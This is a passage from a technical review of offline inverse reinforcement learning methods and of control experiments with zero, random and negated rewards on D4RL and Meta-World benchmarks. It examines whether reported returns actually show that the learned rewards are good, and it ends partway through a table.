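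The model $\hat P$ is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution with its own covariance $\Sigma_i$. The size of the largest covariance serves as a measure of uncertainty, and its negative is the penalty:

$$U(s,a)=-\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

The inner problem is to find the best policy for the current reward $r_\theta$, a network with parameters $\theta$, inside the model:

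$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ is a bonus for randomness, which ensures that the policy gives every action some probability. The outer problem is to choose the reward:

$$\max_\theta\ L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

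With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=e^{Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)}$, where the values $Q_\theta$ and $V_\theta$ include the penalty and the bonus. The log-probability of an expert action is therefore $Q_\theta-V_\theta$. If the model is accurate, the values of successive states cancel when these terms are added up along a trajectory, which leaves

$$\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big]$$

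The first term is what the expert collects, and the second is what the best policy in the model can expect to collect. A reward scores well when the expert comes close to that optimum. The gradient compares the two kinds of trajectory:

$$\nabla\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

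The algorithm alternates between policy and reward, because solving the inner problem fully after every change of reward would take too long:

1. Train the ensemble on the transition dataset and fix the penalty.
2. Improve the policy for 20 simulated episodes, using the current reward plus the penalty. MOPO, an existing model-based offline RL algorithm, does this step.
3. Draw one expert trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the current policy in the model.
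4. Change $\theta$ slightly, so that the reward rises along the expert's trajectory and falls along the policy's.
5. Return to step 2.

The penalty affects the gradient only indirectly, through the policy whose trajectories appear in it. If the penalty alone led the policy to behave like the expert on some dataset, the two terms of the gradient would cancel, and a reward of zero would be a solution. Offline ML-IRL learns only the part of the expert's behaviour that the penalty does not already produce, so the learned reward may change with the transition data even when the expert's goal is the same.

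Zeng and colleagues describe their theory as a guarantee "for reward recovery". They prove that the transition data need to cover only the states and actions the expert visits. For rewards that are linear in fixed features, they also prove that any stationary point comes close to the highest attainable likelihood. If some reward in the family makes the expert's policy optimal, this closeness bounds the divergence between the expert's policy and the learned one, but not the distance between the true and learned rewards, since many rewards lead to the same policy.

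### Offline ML-IRL's scores

Zeng and colleagues ran tests on three robots, each with the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert files of D4RL's v2 release as transition data. They trained their own SAC experts on the true reward and recorded 1, 5 or 10 trajectories of 1,000 steps. The results are averages over six random seeds. BC and ValueDICE used only the expert trajectories, so each has one score per robot. CLARE, another model-based IRL method, also used the transition data. The table shows the returns with five expert trajectories, converted to D4RL's normalised scale.

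| Transition dataset | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | BC | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 76.0 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 94.2 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 103.5 | 103.6 | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 63.8 | 9.0 | 38.3 | 11.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 76.7 | 5.8 | 38.3 | 11.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 92.7 | 7.3 | 38.3 | 11.3 |
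| Walker2d medium | 86.9 | 5.1 | 50.7 | 69.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 87.0 | 6.3 | 50.7 | 69.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 91.5 | 20.9 | 50.7 | 69.5 |

The Hopper results give almost no support to the learned reward. BC, which uses no reward, beats Offline ML-IRL on the medium dataset. With ten expert trajectories, BC also beats it on medium-replay, and ValueDICE beats it on all three Hopper datasets.

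HalfCheetah is much better evidence. The best trajectory in its medium file scores 45.0, yet Offline ML-IRL reaches 63.8. The expert trajectories influence the policy only through the reward, and a penalty for uncertainty gives the robot no incentive to run faster than the data. The reward must therefore have carried some information about the expert. The medium-expert score of 92.7 is less informative, because half of that file is expert behaviour.

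The result still doesn't show that the reward is correct. A reward that merely favours the expert's body positions and speeds could produce the same improvement without measuring forward progress in general.

The settings also depend to some extent on the true reward. Zeng and colleagues took the penalty's form and strength, the number of models and the length of simulated episodes from an earlier study of ordinary offline RL that had fine-tuned MOPO for high true return.

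Some of the results reported for CLARE look unreliable. On HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data, its results with five expert trajectories match those with ten to two decimal places, in both mean and standard deviation. Independent runs are very unlikely to match this closely, so the tables can't show whether CLARE improves with more demonstrations.

### Moving the learned reward to another dataset

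Zeng and colleagues also tested whether their learned reward is useful on data other than the data it was learned from. They learned a reward with the medium-expert file, used it to label every transition in the medium-replay file, and trained a new policy on those labels with MOPO. The new policy performed about as well as running Offline ML-IRL directly on medium-replay, which scores between 78 and 89 on the three robots with ten expert trajectories. They conclude that the method "can recover high-quality reward functions".

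The experiment does rule out the possibility that the final reward is useless by itself. That can happen when a reward and a policy change together, because the policy may learn from the whole sequence of intermediate rewards. Here the final reward, kept fixed, was enough to train a new policy. OTR and similar methods also produce labelled files, so the result bears on ordinary reward-labelling tests.

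But MOPO trained the new policy, with the same kind of uncertainty penalty as before. Zeng and colleagues describe no run in which MOPO trained on the medium-replay file with zero or random reward labels. That comparison is needed on Hopper and Walker2d, because a policy that avoids unfamiliar states may stay upright longer, but it is hardly necessary on HalfCheetah, where a score near 78 is far above anything a half-trained agent would have stored.

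The transfer was also modest. Zeng and colleagues set out to test whether the reward works "across different datasets or environment", but both datasets come from the same robot with the same physics. Changing the robot's body or the ground would have tested whether the reward describes the task or only the expert's way of doing it.

### CLARE puts the pessimism into the reward

In Yue and colleagues' method, CLARE, the pessimism is part of the reward itself. With the weights they use in practice, the reward minimises

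$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a)]+\psi(r)$$

The first two terms lower the reward on simulated behaviour and raise it on the expert's, much as in Offline ML-IRL. The last term, $\psi$, keeps rewards small. The weight $\beta$ depends on whether the model's uncertainty about a transition exceeds a threshold $u$.

When the model's uncertainty about an expert transition is high, $\beta$ is negative and exactly cancels that transition's share of the expert term. CLARE divides the freed weight equally among all transitions with low uncertainty, whether or not they came from the expert. So if uncertainty is high for 40% of the expert transitions, CLARE spreads 40% of the expert's weight over low-uncertainty data, some of it random or mediocre. Its reward therefore reflects low model uncertainty as well as expertise,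 and should differ from the true reward even when the method works as intended.

Zeng and colleagues explain CLARE's low scores in their tests the same way. When the expert data are a small part of the total, the policy matches the whole mixture.

CLARE's second form of pessimism is a BC term in the policy update that raises the probability of recorded actions. Yue and colleagues say this term has no theoretical guarantee but speeds up training. The term also lets the data influence the policy independently of the reward.

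Their main D4RL test used only 10,000 state-action pairs, sampled at random from the files. The data were either all expert, half expert and half medium, or half expert and half random. The test covered Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, with seven seeds. The scores below are converted to the normalised scale and exclude Ant.

| Data | Robot | CLARE | BC | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Hopper | 80.6 | 44.7 | 88.3 |
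| Expert | HalfCheetah | 42.3 | 4.2 | 32.5 |
| Expert | Walker2d | 108.7 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Expert and random | Hopper | 58.7 | 4.0 | 16.7 |
| Expert and random | HalfCheetah | 11.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 62.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

CLARE's advantage is largest when half the data are random, where BC copies random and expert actions alike. But the baselines may be weak. In the CLARE experiments, BC has a return of 242 on HalfCheetah with 10,000 expert pairs, while Zeng and colleagues report 4,936 for BC with the same number of pairs, drawn from ten expert trajectories. The experts and the sampling differ, but a twentyfold gap suggests that the training differed too.

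Yue and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the threshold $u$. For each robot and data mixture, they tried three values and kept the one with the highest score. On Walker2d with half random data, the three values gave returns of 2,897, 2,990 and 1,083, so the choice can greatly affect the return.

To test the reward itself, they trained a new SAC policy in the real simulator with the learned reward in place of the true one. They call it "highly instructive for online learning". This training doesn't use the dynamics model, the BC term or the fixed dataset, so the policy can't succeed just because its training algorithm stays close to recorded actions.

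The evidence remains somewhat ambiguous because the learned reward still favours familiar states. Yue and colleagues found that training was more stable with the learned reward than with the true one, which they attribute to the learned reward's built-in conservatism. They don't compare it with a positive constant reward, which would already be enough for SAC to learn to stay upright on Hopper.

### Worst-case dynamics in place of a penalty

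Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the explicit penalty. They assume that an expert acts on its own beliefs about how the world works, so its actions are evidence about those beliefs as well as about its reward. Their method, BM-IRL, estimates both at once:

$$\max_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s;\theta_1,\theta_2)+\lambda\log\hat P_{\theta_2}(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

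Here $\theta_1$ determines the reward, $\theta_2$ determines the expert's presumed model of the world, and $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy under that reward and model. A large $\lambda$ corresponds to confidence that the expert understands the environment well.

With a large $\lambda$, the model must predict recorded transitions accurately but can predict almost anything elsewhere. Training then pushes its predictions outside the data towards outcomes that are bad for the learner, so the policy stays near the data. RM-IRL, a simpler version of the algorithm, uses this worst-case training directly.

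Joint estimation makes the reward harder to identify. If an expert keeps heading for a state, that state may be rewarding, or the expert may wrongly believe that it leads somewhere good. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't fully separate these explanations and that their prior favoring accurate beliefs helps only to some extent.

In a 5-by-5 grid where only one corner is valuable, a correctly learned reward would give that corner 1.00, on a scale where the reward values add up to 1. BM-IRL gave it 0.43 and 0.41 with the two larger values of $\lambda$, and 0.21 with the smallest. A method that trained the model first and then kept it fixed gave it 0.36. All of them ranked the correct corner highest, but even the best put more than half of the reward on other squares, despite having 100 demonstrations in a grid of only 25 states.

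For the D4RL robots, Wei and colleagues report only policy returns and make claims only about robust policies. They used ten D4RL expert trajectories, the same three kinds of transition data as Zeng and colleagues, and five seeds. They evaluated each policy only after the last training epoch and copied the baseline scores from the earlier paper.

Wei and colleagues' two algorithms had the best results in six of the nine settings and were close to the best in two more. In the ninth, HalfCheetah medium-replay, Offline ML-IRL did much better. They suspect that worst-case training was too conservative for data with so little expert coverage. If so, changing the type of pessimism can change the return substantially even when the demonstrations stay the same.

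### Reading a reward off a value function

*IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids the inner RL problem by learning a value function directly from the demonstrations. In the entropy-regularised setting, an optimal policy follows from $Q$ alone, and rearranging the usual equation for $Q$ gives the reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

For a fixed policy, $Q$-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one. A method can therefore search for a $Q$-function instead of a reward, and the $Q$-function also yields the policy. But even a badly fitted $Q$-function has a corresponding reward, so being able to compute a reward from $Q$ is no evidence that the reward is right.

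IQ-Learn's results on D4RL are mixed. It beats CLARE on Hopper with expert data in Yue and colleagues' test, but Zeng and colleagues left it out of their tables because its performance was unstable.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, also obtain the reward from a value function, but they train the components one after another. They start with a diffusion policy, an imitation model that turns random noise into an action through repeated small corrections. To make those corrections, it learns which change to an action would make it more typical of the expert. If the expert is optimal in the entropy-regularised sense, this direction is also the one in which $Q$ rises fastest:

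$$\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=\frac1\varepsilon\nabla_aQ(s,a)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the weight of the entropy bonus, and the formula assumes that all actions are equally likely before any reward applies. One network learns $Q$ by matching these slopes and giving each expert action a higher value than slightly altered copies of it. A second network then estimates $V$.

The slopes show how actions compare within a state, but not how states compare with each other. Adding any function $b(s)$ to $Q$ and $V$ leaves the policy unchanged and changes the reward by $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$. Loop-Free IRL picks the $b$ that keeps the implied rewards small and the value of final states at zero. The last step fits a reward network to $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. In most settings, all the steps together take a third to a half of the fastest baseline's training time.

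Part of the recovered reward is a convention, because the demonstrations don't determine $b$. The baseline policy, which sets how likely each action is before any reward is considered, is also a choice. When Chen and colleagues replaced equal likelihood with a Gaussian policy, returns fell on Walker2d and rose on Hopper. They say that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown baseline policy from the reward.

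Their main tests use expert trajectories from Minari's regenerated D4RL data, with 2,000 for each of three ball mazes, 19 for FrankaKitchen and 200 for the Adroit pen. They also use 200 expert trajectories from Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. None of these tests uses D4RL's locomotion files. Each result is an average over five runs.

For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues trained a new SAC policy on the learned reward. SAC has no built-in pessimism, so pessimism can't explain a good result, as it could with MOPO. They describe the rewards as "highly effective". With the default settings, however, the policy reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the smallest maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. SAC might struggle in the larger mazes even with the true reward, but they don't describe that comparison.

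### Ranking good trajectories above bad ones

For Push-T and the pen task, Chen and colleagues tested the learned rewards without training a policy on them. They assembled equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality trajectories, scored them with each reward, and measured how often the score identified the right group. Since no policy is involved, the result can't be improved by pessimism in offline RL or by a dataset that yields good policies even when the reward is wrong.

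Offline ML-IRL did badly on this test. Its reward classified 66.0% of the pen trajectories and 42.7% of the Push-T trajectories correctly. Guessing would get 50%. Its rewards also had the lowest average correlation with the true reward among the nine methods compared. These tasks differ from the ones Zeng and colleagues used, and Offline ML-IRL, as a baseline, may have been tuned less carefully. But the results show that a method that produces good policies on D4RL's robots can produce rewards that fail a simple ranking test on other tasks.

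A reward that measures only resemblance to the demonstrations can pass this test if the good trajectories resemble them more than the bad ones do. A positive constant reward can also pass if the good trajectories are longer and the score is a sum over time steps. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the two groups or whether the trajectory lengths matched. A harder test would compare trajectories that are all unlike the demonstrations, or include good solutions that the expert never used.

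### Reward or pessimism?

None of these four papers describes a run that keeps the whole training procedure and replaces the learned reward with an uninformative one.

| Work | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward | Trajectory ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 3 robots, 3 datasets each | MOPO, on another dataset | none |
| Yue and colleagues | 4 robots, 3 data mixtures each | SAC, in the simulator | none |
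| Wei and colleagues | 3 robots, 3 datasets each | none | none |
| Chen and colleagues | none; the method has no such policy | SAC, in the mazes and kitchen | Push-T and pen |

Several of their experiments vary the conservatism instead. When Yue and colleagues removed the weights $\beta$ from CLARE, its performance fell, so the conservatism accounts for part of the return. This result doesn't show how much return would remain with the conservatism alone.

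One of their baselines, MOMAX, suggests that pessimism is sometimes not enough. It combines ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with COMBO, a pessimistic offline RL algorithm. Trained on expert data alone, it had returns of 34.5 on Hopper and −0.4 on HalfCheetah, close to a random policy's. It should have done well if staying near the data guaranteed success. But MOMAX's reward changes throughout training and may steer the policy away from the expert, so we can't infer from its failure how well a policy would do with a constant reward.

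A simple run missing from the Offline ML-IRL experiments would fix the reward at zero and skip step 4, so that the policy follows only the uncertainty penalty and the entropy bonus. Comparing its score with the reported return on each of the nine datasets would show how much the learned reward added.

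## Control runs with zero, constant, random and negated rewards

A control run repeats the training with an uninformative or negated reward in place of the learned one. If the policy still scores about as well, its score is not evidence that the learned reward is good. Two research groups have compared such runs on D4RL with runs that use the true reward. Their results also apply to learned rewards, because if training with zero rewards produces a good policy, it doesn't need a reward, whether true or learned.

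Replacing the true rewards with zeros should reduce IQL to BC. A positive constant favours staying upright on Hopper and Walker2d, if the data mark each fall as the end of an episode. Random rewards between 0 and 1 amount to a constant of 0.5 plus noise. Negating the true reward keeps all its information but reverses the sign, so a learner that maximised the negated reward perfectly would get the lowest possible true return.

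### Zero and average rewards with AWR

In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) wanted to learn rewards from people's preferences between pairs of recorded trajectory segments. To test their method on D4RL, they first had to find datasets on which the reward matters. Freire and colleagues (2020) had already shown that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate a policy on standard RL benchmarks. The journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), reports the same returns but summarises them with a different formula.

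The experiment covers 17 datasets: five each for Hopper and HalfCheetah, three for FrankaKitchen, and two each for Maze2D and Flow. For each dataset, Shin and colleagues trained policies with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. They report raw returns averaged over three random seeds, with no measure of spread.

Their main learner was advantage-weighted regression (AWR). It fits a value $V(s)$ to the returns recorded after each state, then trains the policy by weighted BC:

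$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{(G(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}\Big]$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the return recorded after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ controls how much the weights differ. Like IQL, AWR becomes BC when every reward is zero. The table shows ten of the 17 results.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | "Random" | Degradation, 2021 (%) | Degradation, 2023 (%) |
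|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 45.9 | 87.3 |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 66.7 | 86.3 |
| Flow merge, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 27.0 | 57.7 |
| Hopper medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 539.1 | 20.0 |
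| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Kitchen mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

On Hopper's medium data, AWR did slightly better with the average reward than with the true one. The difference means little with only three seeds, but AWR clearly gained nothing from the true reward there. In the medium maze, however, replacing the true reward reduced the return by about three quarters.

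### The degradation percentage

The 2023 paper summarises each row with a degradation percentage:

$$100\times\frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}}-\max(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}}),\,0\big)}{J_{\text{true}}-\min(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}})}$$

Each $J$ is a return from the table. The numerator is the gap between the true reward and its best alternative, and the denominator is the gap between the true reward and its worst alternative. For Maze2D medium,

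$$100\times\frac{134.6-44.8}{134.6-30.5}=100\times\frac{89.8}{104.1}\approx 86.3$$

For Hopper medium the numerator is zero, because the average reward beat the true one.

In the 2021 version, Shin and colleagues divided by the absolute value of $J_{\text{true}}$ instead, which gives 66.7% for the same maze. That formula fails when the true-reward return is close to zero. A robot trained on HalfCheetah's random data barely moves with or without the true reward, yet the formula gives 539.1% for a drop of only 59.3 units of return, or about half a point on D4RL's normalised scale.

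The newer formula has a different weakness. If all the alternatives have similar returns, the percentage is close to 100 however small the drop is. For instance, if the true reward gives a return of 100 and the three alternatives each give 99, the degradation is 100%. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the returns.

Both versions select the same five datasets for later experiments (the two mazes, Flow merge, HalfCheetah random and Kitchen complete), although the threshold fell from 25% in 2021 to 20% in 2023. Kitchen complete, at 25.0%, is exactly on the 2021 threshold. HalfCheetah random is at 19.98% when calculated from the printed returns, just under the 2023 threshold.

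### The "random" column and the kitchen

The column labelled "random" almost certainly gives the return of a policy that acts at random, rather than of one trained on random rewards. The value is −285.8 for all five HalfCheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five Hopper datasets, and the same values appear in the paper's tables for three other algorithms. Training on random rewards would have given different results across datasets and algorithms. The HalfCheetah value is also close to −280.18, D4RL's reference return for a random policy, and the appendix compares the average-reward and zero-reward results with "a purely random policy".

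The study's tables contain no random-reward run, although Li and colleagues say it found that AWR can learn well from random or zero rewards.

Including a random policy changes some of the degradation percentages. In the medium maze, the random policy scores 44.8, better than AWR trained with zero rewards or the average reward, so its score determines the numerator. Without the random policy, the degradation would be 96.2%. On HalfCheetah, the random policy scores much worse than any trained policy, so its score determines the denominator and makes the percentage smaller.

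The kitchen figures are less reliable. For Kitchen mixed, the printed average-reward score of 0.5 is higher than the true-reward score of 0.3, so the degradation should be zero, but both versions list 16.7%, which rounding can't explain. That percentage would fit a true-reward score of 0.30 and a best alternative of 0.25, so the 0.5 may be a misprint. For Kitchen complete, rounding could hide a real drop, but only a small one.

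### When the learner fails with the true reward

Shin and colleagues conclude that expert data make the reward unnecessary, since a trivial reward "often leads to expert performance", but the AWR results don't show this. On HalfCheetah's expert data, AWR's returns barely depend on the reward, but they are all bad. Its return with the true reward is 467.8, a normalised score of 6. On Hopper's expert data, its normalised score is 18.

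AWR with zero rewards should be the same as BC, but BC scores 92.9 on HalfCheetah's expert data in Li and colleagues' experiments, compared with 6 for zero-reward AWR. The training, rather than the data, probably causes AWR's low score.

Shin and colleagues' appendix results for BEAR, another offline RL algorithm, support the conclusion better. On HalfCheetah's expert data, BEAR scores 93.5 with the true reward, 93.0 with the average reward and 87.9 with zero reward (converted to the normalised scale). BEAR clearly works here, and it does almost as well without the true reward.

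The same caution applies to Hopper's medium-replay data, because a control run is informative only if the same learner does well with the true reward. AWR shows no degradation there, but its true-reward score is only about 33, while PSPI, one of the algorithms that Li and colleagues tested, reaches 101.4. AWR's insensitivity on this dataset reflects its failure to use the reward, so we can infer little from it about how a stronger learner would respond.

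### Five algorithms and three wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies in all in a much larger experiment. They replaced the true reward with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negation. The D4RL part covers five v2 datasets (random, medium-replay, medium, medium-expert and expert) for each of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They evaluated the final policy of each run over 50 episodes and averaged the scores over ten seeds.

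They chose five offline RL algorithms that handle missing data in different ways:

- ATAC and PSPI train the policy against a critic, a network that looks for value estimates unfavourable to the policy but still roughly consistent with the data. Both have theoretical guarantees of pessimism.
- CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the data do not contain.
- IQL evaluates only recorded actions.
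- The Decision Transformer (DT) predicts the next action from recent history and a target return, and has no explicit pessimism.

The table shows the normalised scores for ATAC, with BC for comparison.

| Dataset | BC | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
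| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d random | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
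| HalfCheetah random | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Expert data leave almost no room for improvement, and on all three robots ATAC's scores with wrong rewards are within about three points of its score with the true reward. The other algorithms do nearly as well on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but on Hopper IQL falls to between 48.5 and 73.5, and CQL falls to 0.7 with zero or random rewards.

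The strangest result is on Hopper's medium data, where all three wrong rewards beat the true one with ATAC and beat BC by about 40 points. PSPI gives similar results, scoring 88.4 to 92.7 with the wrong rewards and 94.5 with the true one. A score of 90 on this dataset with either algorithm would therefore not be evidence about the quality of a learned reward, even if the BC baseline scored 53.

The reward matters more on medium-replay data, which mix many stages of training. ATAC's headroom is 24.3 points on Hopper and 18.5 on Walker2d. Policies trained with wrong rewards still score far above BC. On Walker2d, ATAC reaches 67.2 with zero rewards, while BC reaches only 19.3. BC is therefore a poor substitute for a zero-reward run when the learner is ATAC or PSPI.

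Some of these policies score high without walking much. On Hopper's medium-replay data, PSPI with negated rewards scores 31.0 and stays upright for the full 1,000 steps in every evaluation. A robot that stands still for a whole episode also scores 31, so the policy has probably learned only to balance. ATAC's 30.5 on Hopper's random data may have the same explanation, since its evaluation episodes last 959 steps on average.

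### Negated rewards on mixed data

The medium-expert datasets show that a negated reward can have a clear effect without ruining the policy. With negated rewards, ATAC scores 41.0 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and 41.4 on its medium data. It scores 72.7 on both datasets for Walker2d, and 90.4 and 91.5 respectively for Hopper. ATAC seems to have learned the behavior in the weaker half of each medium-expert file, which was the worst the data allowed, and on Hopper that behavior still scores about 90.

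HalfCheetah shows the clearest gap between scores with the true reward and scores with a wrong one. On its medium-expert data, ATAC drops by 45 points when the reward is wrong, and IQL falls from 94.8 to 70.8 at best. On the medium data, most algorithms score between 49 and 57 with the true reward but no higher than 43.5 with a wrong one, close to BC's 42.2.

DT is an exception on nearly every dataset. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data it scores 78.8 with the true reward and between 78.3 and 81.1 with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues suggest that DT hardly reacts to the reward because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns. DT would be a bad downstream learner for testing a reward, since its score would barely change if the reward were wrong.

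### Goal-reaching tasks from Meta-World

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. For each task they recorded 10 trajectories from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They measured how often each policy succeeded on 50 new goals.

ATAC's average success rate over the 15 tasks, calculated from the individual task rates, hardly depends on the reward. It is 73% with the true reward, 72% with zero reward and 71% with the negated reward. BC averages 71%. IQL averages 69% with the true reward and 70% with zero reward, but only 56% with the negated reward.

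Rewards make a large difference on some tasks, which is hard to see in the averages. ATAC's success rate at inserting an object by hand falls from 80% to 36% when the rewards are zero. In peg insertion, IQL succeeds about 60% of the time with true or zero rewards and 11% with negated ones. CQL's success rate at opening a door falls from 82% to 7% with zero rewards.

The result also depends on a change to the tasks. In the original environment, every episode lasts 500 steps, whether or not it succeeds. Li and colleagues instead ended an episode as soon as the arm reached the goal and marked this ending in the data. They say that data from the original fixed-length episodes would not generally favour good policies under wrong rewards.

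### The estimated positive bias

To compare datasets, Li and colleagues combine the three control scores into one number:

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\big\}}$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on each wrong reward. The number is close to 1 if at least one wrong reward produces a very poor policy. It becomes infinite if even the worst of these policies matches the best possible return.

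With normalised scores and $\hat J^*=100$, ATAC's estimate for Hopper medium is

$$\frac{100}{100-91.5}\approx 11.8$$

and for HalfCheetah medium-expert it is $100/(100-41.0)\approx 1.7$. A reference of 100 also fits the published chart, which marks only the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d as infinite. Those are the only two on which all of ATAC's control scores exceed 100.

The bias estimate helps find datasets that yield good policies whatever the reward, but a low value doesn't guarantee that a test can distinguish rewards. On HalfCheetah's random data, ATAC scores 2.2 with every reward, including the true one, so the headroom is zero even though the estimated bias is $100/97.8\approx 1.02$, almost the minimum.

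The number also depends on the algorithm. For Hopper's expert data, it is infinite with ATAC but about 1.01 with CQL, whose lowest control score is 0.7. The dataset is the same, so the difference must come from how the two algorithms learn.

### Tuning the controls on the true reward

Li and colleagues tuned one or two settings of each algorithm except DT, trying at most four combinations. For each dataset and reward, they kept the combination with the highest score under the true reward over two seeds, then ran it on ten new seeds. They therefore used the true reward to choose the settings, although the policies had no access to it during training.

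The choices for ATAC's tuned setting, also called $\beta$, suggest that tuning mattered. This setting determines how closely the critic's values must agree with the recorded rewards. The best $\beta$ was 1 or less on 14 of the 15 datasets with negated rewards, but on only eight with the true reward. Tuning could thus reduce the influence of a misleading reward, but someone without access to the true score would not have known to choose a low $\beta$.

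Two seeds are too few for reliable tuning. On Hopper's medium-expert data with random rewards, PSPI scored 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 on the new seeds. Some of the published control scores might therefore have been higher with another setting.

Controls tuned on the true score can still be fair. Dong and colleagues tuned ReBRAC on the true score for each of their reward labels, so a fair control for their results would need the same tuning. If a learned-reward policy uses fixed settings, the control should use them too.

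### Removing the terminal transitions

The other confound is more serious. In the Hopper and Walker2d runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted every terminal transition, meaning every step on which the robot fell, but they kept these transitions in the main run with the true reward. The runs therefore differ in both rewards and data.

They deleted this data because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of a real next state when an episode ends in a fall. Their theory also treats staying within the recorded states as safe, so including falls would make lying on the ground count as safe.

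Deleting the terminal transitions removes an incentive to stay upright from the random-reward runs, because positive rewards favour longer survival only if the training data show that a fall ends the episode. It also removes an incentive to fall from the negated-reward runs. Negation makes most rewards negative, so falling early would tend to increase the return if the data included the falls. Li and colleagues don't report any wrong-reward runs with the terminal transitions left in, so the robustness to negated rewards on Hopper and Walker2d may depend on deleting them.

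The table gives IQL and CQL scores for the true reward without terminal transitions, alongside the zero-reward controls. Removing the terminal transitions separates their effect from that of the reward.

| Dataset | IQL, true | IQL, true, no terminals | IQL, zero, no terminals | CQL, true | CQL, true, no terminals | CQL, zero, no terminals |
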